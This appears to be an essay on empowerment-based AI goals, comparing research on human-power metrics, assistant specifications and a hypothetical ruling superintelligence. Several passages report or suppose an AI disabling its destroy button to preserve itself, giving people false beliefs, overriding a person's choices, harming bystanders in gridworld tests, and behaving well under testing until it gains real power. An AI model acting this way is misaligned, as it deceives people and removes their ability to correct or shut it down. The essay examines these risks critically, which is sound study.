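The maximum matters when some actions have the same result. Suppose two of three doors lead to the kitchen and one leads to the garden. Choosing each door equally often gives only 0.92 bits, because she ends up in the kitchen two-thirds of the time. Choosing the garden half the time gives 1 bit, which is the correct value when she can reach two places.

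An AI with this goal would unlock doors for her without needing to know where she wanted to go. It might also give her useless options. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an AI maximising empowerment can prefer to give a person broad influence over things unrelated to any goal they might have. For example, a panel of ten lights she can switch on and off has 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, which gives her 10 bits of empowerment. A panel with four buttons that bring food, water, a doctor and a taxi gives her only 2. If someone rewired the second panel so that every button brought the wrong thing, it would still give her 2 bits, although she would never get what she wanted if she trusted the labels.

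Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham therefore count goals instead. Their measure, in the form that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive from a set of axioms, is

I = log2 Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals a person might have. C is the chance that they would reach a goal if they tried, reduced if it would take a long time. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable outcomes. With ζ = 2, a man who can choose between two certain results has 1 bit of power. If he can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results between them, he has log2(4 × ¼) = 0.

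This measure avoids the problem with the lights, because a pattern of lights counts as a possible goal only if the designers list it as one. But the choice of measure matters a lot in practice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, Heitzig and Potham's measure and a third one in random simulated environments, and found that they agreed on which situation was best for the person only about half the time. They don't claim that any of the three would be a safe goal for an AI.

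### What the experiments found

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) reports a test of an earlier version of its measure in a small simulated grid. A simulated human wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door but couldn't open it. The robot didn't know about the green square, and its only goal was to increase the human's power to reach any open square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the human's way. This shows that an AI can be useful without knowing what someone wants, at least in a setting with only one person and one door.

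Helping one person can harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, calculated from what the user was likely to do rather than from the best possible pattern of actions. Others tried to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The researchers generated 400 random layouts and counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted randomly.

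| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost, if the assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander lost, if it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Nobody had told the assistants to harm anyone. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user, perhaps because they treated its movements as noise.

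The last row is some evidence for giving an AI the goal of preserving options, since the most capable assistants harmed the bystander much less often with that goal than with the other. But they still harmed it in about a quarter of the layouts, and the percentages don't show how much the bystander lost each time.

A singleton would presumably count everyone as a user. Yang and colleagues tried something similar by giving the assistant the goal of maximising the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new goal increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers also note that there is no agreed way to decide how much weight to give each person.

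Heitzig and Potham would give the most weight to people with the least power. They add up 2^(−ξI) over everyone, where I is a person's power in bits, and have the AI keep the total small. A larger ξ protects the weak more strongly. In the 2025 version they set ξ to 1, so that no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. But gains to two other people can, because if both go from two options to five, the total falls by 0.6, and the victim's loss adds only 0.5. ξ would have to be about 33 for one person's last choice to outweigh any gains to everyone else on Earth.

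### Is it meddling to maximise someone's options?

Suppose the man who wants permanent bliss can reach any of 1,024 goals with certainty, which gives him 10 bits of power. One of them is the operation. If the AI forbids it, he has 1,023 goals left and loses about 0.0014 bits. If the AI allows it, he will never pursue anything again, and by one way of counting, his power falls to zero. An AI that cared about his future options would forbid it.

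Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to give someone the means to harm themselves only if it believes the person most probably won't use them. The man has said he will use the device, so their AI would at least withhold it, and the same reasoning would favour stopping him from building one.

But the answer depends on the formula. Klyubin's empowerment counts what a person could do, whether or not they would ever want to, so a blissful man with working arms and legs would lose none of it. The version Yang and colleagues used is based on what people are likely to do, so his score would fall almost to zero. Heitzig and Potham's formula measures how well he would do if he pursued each goal, so the result depends on how the AI models a man who can't pursue any. The designers might choose one of these formulas because it was easy to compute, and that choice would decide whether the AI was a peacekeeper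 or a hard paternalist.

People often want fewer options. A monk takes vows, and a couple with a new baby give up many things they used to do. The Philippine savers who locked up their money would have looked less free to an AI that counted what they could spend that week, though it might have approved if it looked further ahead. An AI that kept everyone's options open would interfere with many choices that shape people's lives.

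It would also decide how many options to show people. An AI that maximised Klyubin's measure would offer as many as possible, but Heitzig and Potham's AI would try not to overwhelm anyone. In a simple model, it would offer about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

choices, where β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for their goal. With ζ = 2, someone with a β of 2 would get about 6 choices, and someone with a β of 3 would get 19. This might be good service from a waiter, but a ruler that did it would run into the objection about equal standing.

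Other consequences seem more reassuring. The AI would make binding promises about its behaviour so that people could plan around it, and it would ask them to confirm commands. In one example where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it would require one confirmation before obeying an order. But it might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them cooperate. And if it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable only the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this is undesirable. It is a serious drawback for anyone who worries about domination, since a ruler that judged itself useful enough would never let people get rid of it.

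### Training an AI to respect people's choices

Developers could also rely on the AI's character. They already try to train assistants to help people without running their lives, and some have published what they are aiming for.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) is Anthropic's description of the character it wants its Claude models to have. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, with substantial contributions from Joe Carlsmith, who also wrote about leaving the paperclip collectors alone. The document tells Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then try to do it their way. Claude should also care about the user's long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It may let people rely on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For instance,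 someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in programming.

Under these instructions, Claude resembles the singleton that persuades and then gives way, but with a small element of extrapolated volition, because it has to guess what people would endorse. It sometimes guesses wrong, as it did for the users who regretted sending the messages it wrote.

Claude's constitution relies mainly on judgement and reserves strict rules for a few things Claude must never do. Rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Training a model on a narrow rule can also affect its behavior more broadly. A model trained to always recommend professional help when people discuss their feelings, even when this doesn't help them, might learn that it is the kind of AI that cares more about protecting itself than about them. If the same is true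 of a singleton, training it to ignore every kind of self-harm might teach it not to care about people, which would make it a dangerous peacekeeper.

OpenAI gives its models less room for judgement. The Model Spec sets out a chain of command where a few fixed rules from OpenAI come first and developers and users can change most of the rest. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without asking them to justify the business. OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because it would then have to settle moral questions on everyone's behalf. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes the aim as helping users "make their own best decisions", which includes giving them critical feedback without steering them with an agenda.

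People who follow AI safety disagree about whether an AI is safer with long-term goals or with only instructions to follow. In a LessWrong discussion, *Claude's new constitution*, one participant reported that many acquaintances preferred OpenAI's approach because they feared that an AI with long-term goals might decide to evade human control for the greater good, whereas one that only followed current instructions would have less reason to. But if a singleton obeyed OpenAI, OpenAI would be the real singleton, because it would be at the top of the chain of command.

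Either kind of training can also fail. OpenAI says that no training can cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. A superintelligence that became the ruler of the world would be in a very new situation, so it might not behave as it did in training.

### How well do assistants support people's agency?

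*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested whether AI assistants help people stay in control of their own decisions. It used language models to write realistic requests and grade the answers on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating users' values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries.

The assistants gave low to moderate support for people's agency overall, and this varied a good deal between developers. Anthropic's models scored highest on average but lowest on avoiding manipulation of users' values. More capable models weren't consistently better, and neither were models with more training in following instructions, so developers can't assume that respect for people's agency will improve as models do. The tests are from 2025, and newer models might score differently.

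Some of the six behaviours also conflict. An assistant that encourages learning will sometimes teach someone who only wanted the answer, which would be a little disrespectful by the constitution's standards. A single score for "agency" hides the disagreement between people who want an AI to do as they ask and people who want it to make them more capable.

### A humble superintelligence

*Humble Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, proposes a different character for a superintelligence. It could be humble, like a professor who knows far more about Kant than a student but accepts that the student may be right about a particular passage. It could be cautious, testing a change on a small scale before going further. And it could be multilateral, seeking people's support before acting, without manipulating them to get it.

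Schwitzgebel mainly argues against the idea that anyone who thinks A is better than B should bring about A. Under that rule, if one person can bring about A alone, A will happen even if 99 people in 100 prefer B. A singleton is always in that person's position because it never needs anyone's help. A humble singleton would often decide not to do what it thought best.

Requiring humility would restrain a guardian more than a peacekeeper. A humble AI could explain both sides of the question to the man who wants permanent bliss and let him choose, since it might be wrong about him. But it couldn't wait for an invader's approval before stopping an invasion, so somebody would have to decide whose support it needed. Schwitzgebel would also have it consult other superintelligences with different designs and goals, but a singleton that prevented rivals might have no equals to consult except those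 it had made or allowed.

Schwitzgebel also imagines a Daoist superintelligence that watches people as a nature lover watches wild animals, and lets nature take its "sometimes painful course". One reader, Jared Harris, thought this could turn into preserving natural beauty against people's wishes, or into manipulating them without their noticing, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. A later comment called the Daoist attitude dangerous because it would give the AI an almost unlimited licence to "manage" people. Game wardens, for example, value wild deer but still shoot some for the good of the herd. To avoid this, the AI would have to treat people as conversation partners whose objections counted, which is closer to the professor's humility.

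### From assistant to ruler

Good results with assistants would be weak evidence about a singleton. An assistant can respect a woman's decision partly because her friends and doctors will help if it goes badly, and the law restrains anyone who tries to exploit her. A singleton might be the only one able to help, so the same restraint would do more harm. She can also close the assistant or switch to a competitor, and the developer can retrain it if it behaves badly. Nobody could close, replace or retrain a singleton that turned out to be meddlesome.

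Anthropic also relies on this kind of correction. Its constitution tells Claude to put human oversight above its own ethical judgement for now, because "our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values" may fail. A singleton that nobody could overrule would have only its own values to rely on, and Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude's values enough to leave them unchecked.

Developers could test a future AI in simulations where it seemed to be in charge. But it might guess that it was being tested, as a person offered a bribe by a stranger might suspect a police sting, and behave well until it had real power. Giving it power gradually, first over a town and then over a country, would reveal some faults while people could still remove it, but not how it would behave once they couldn't.
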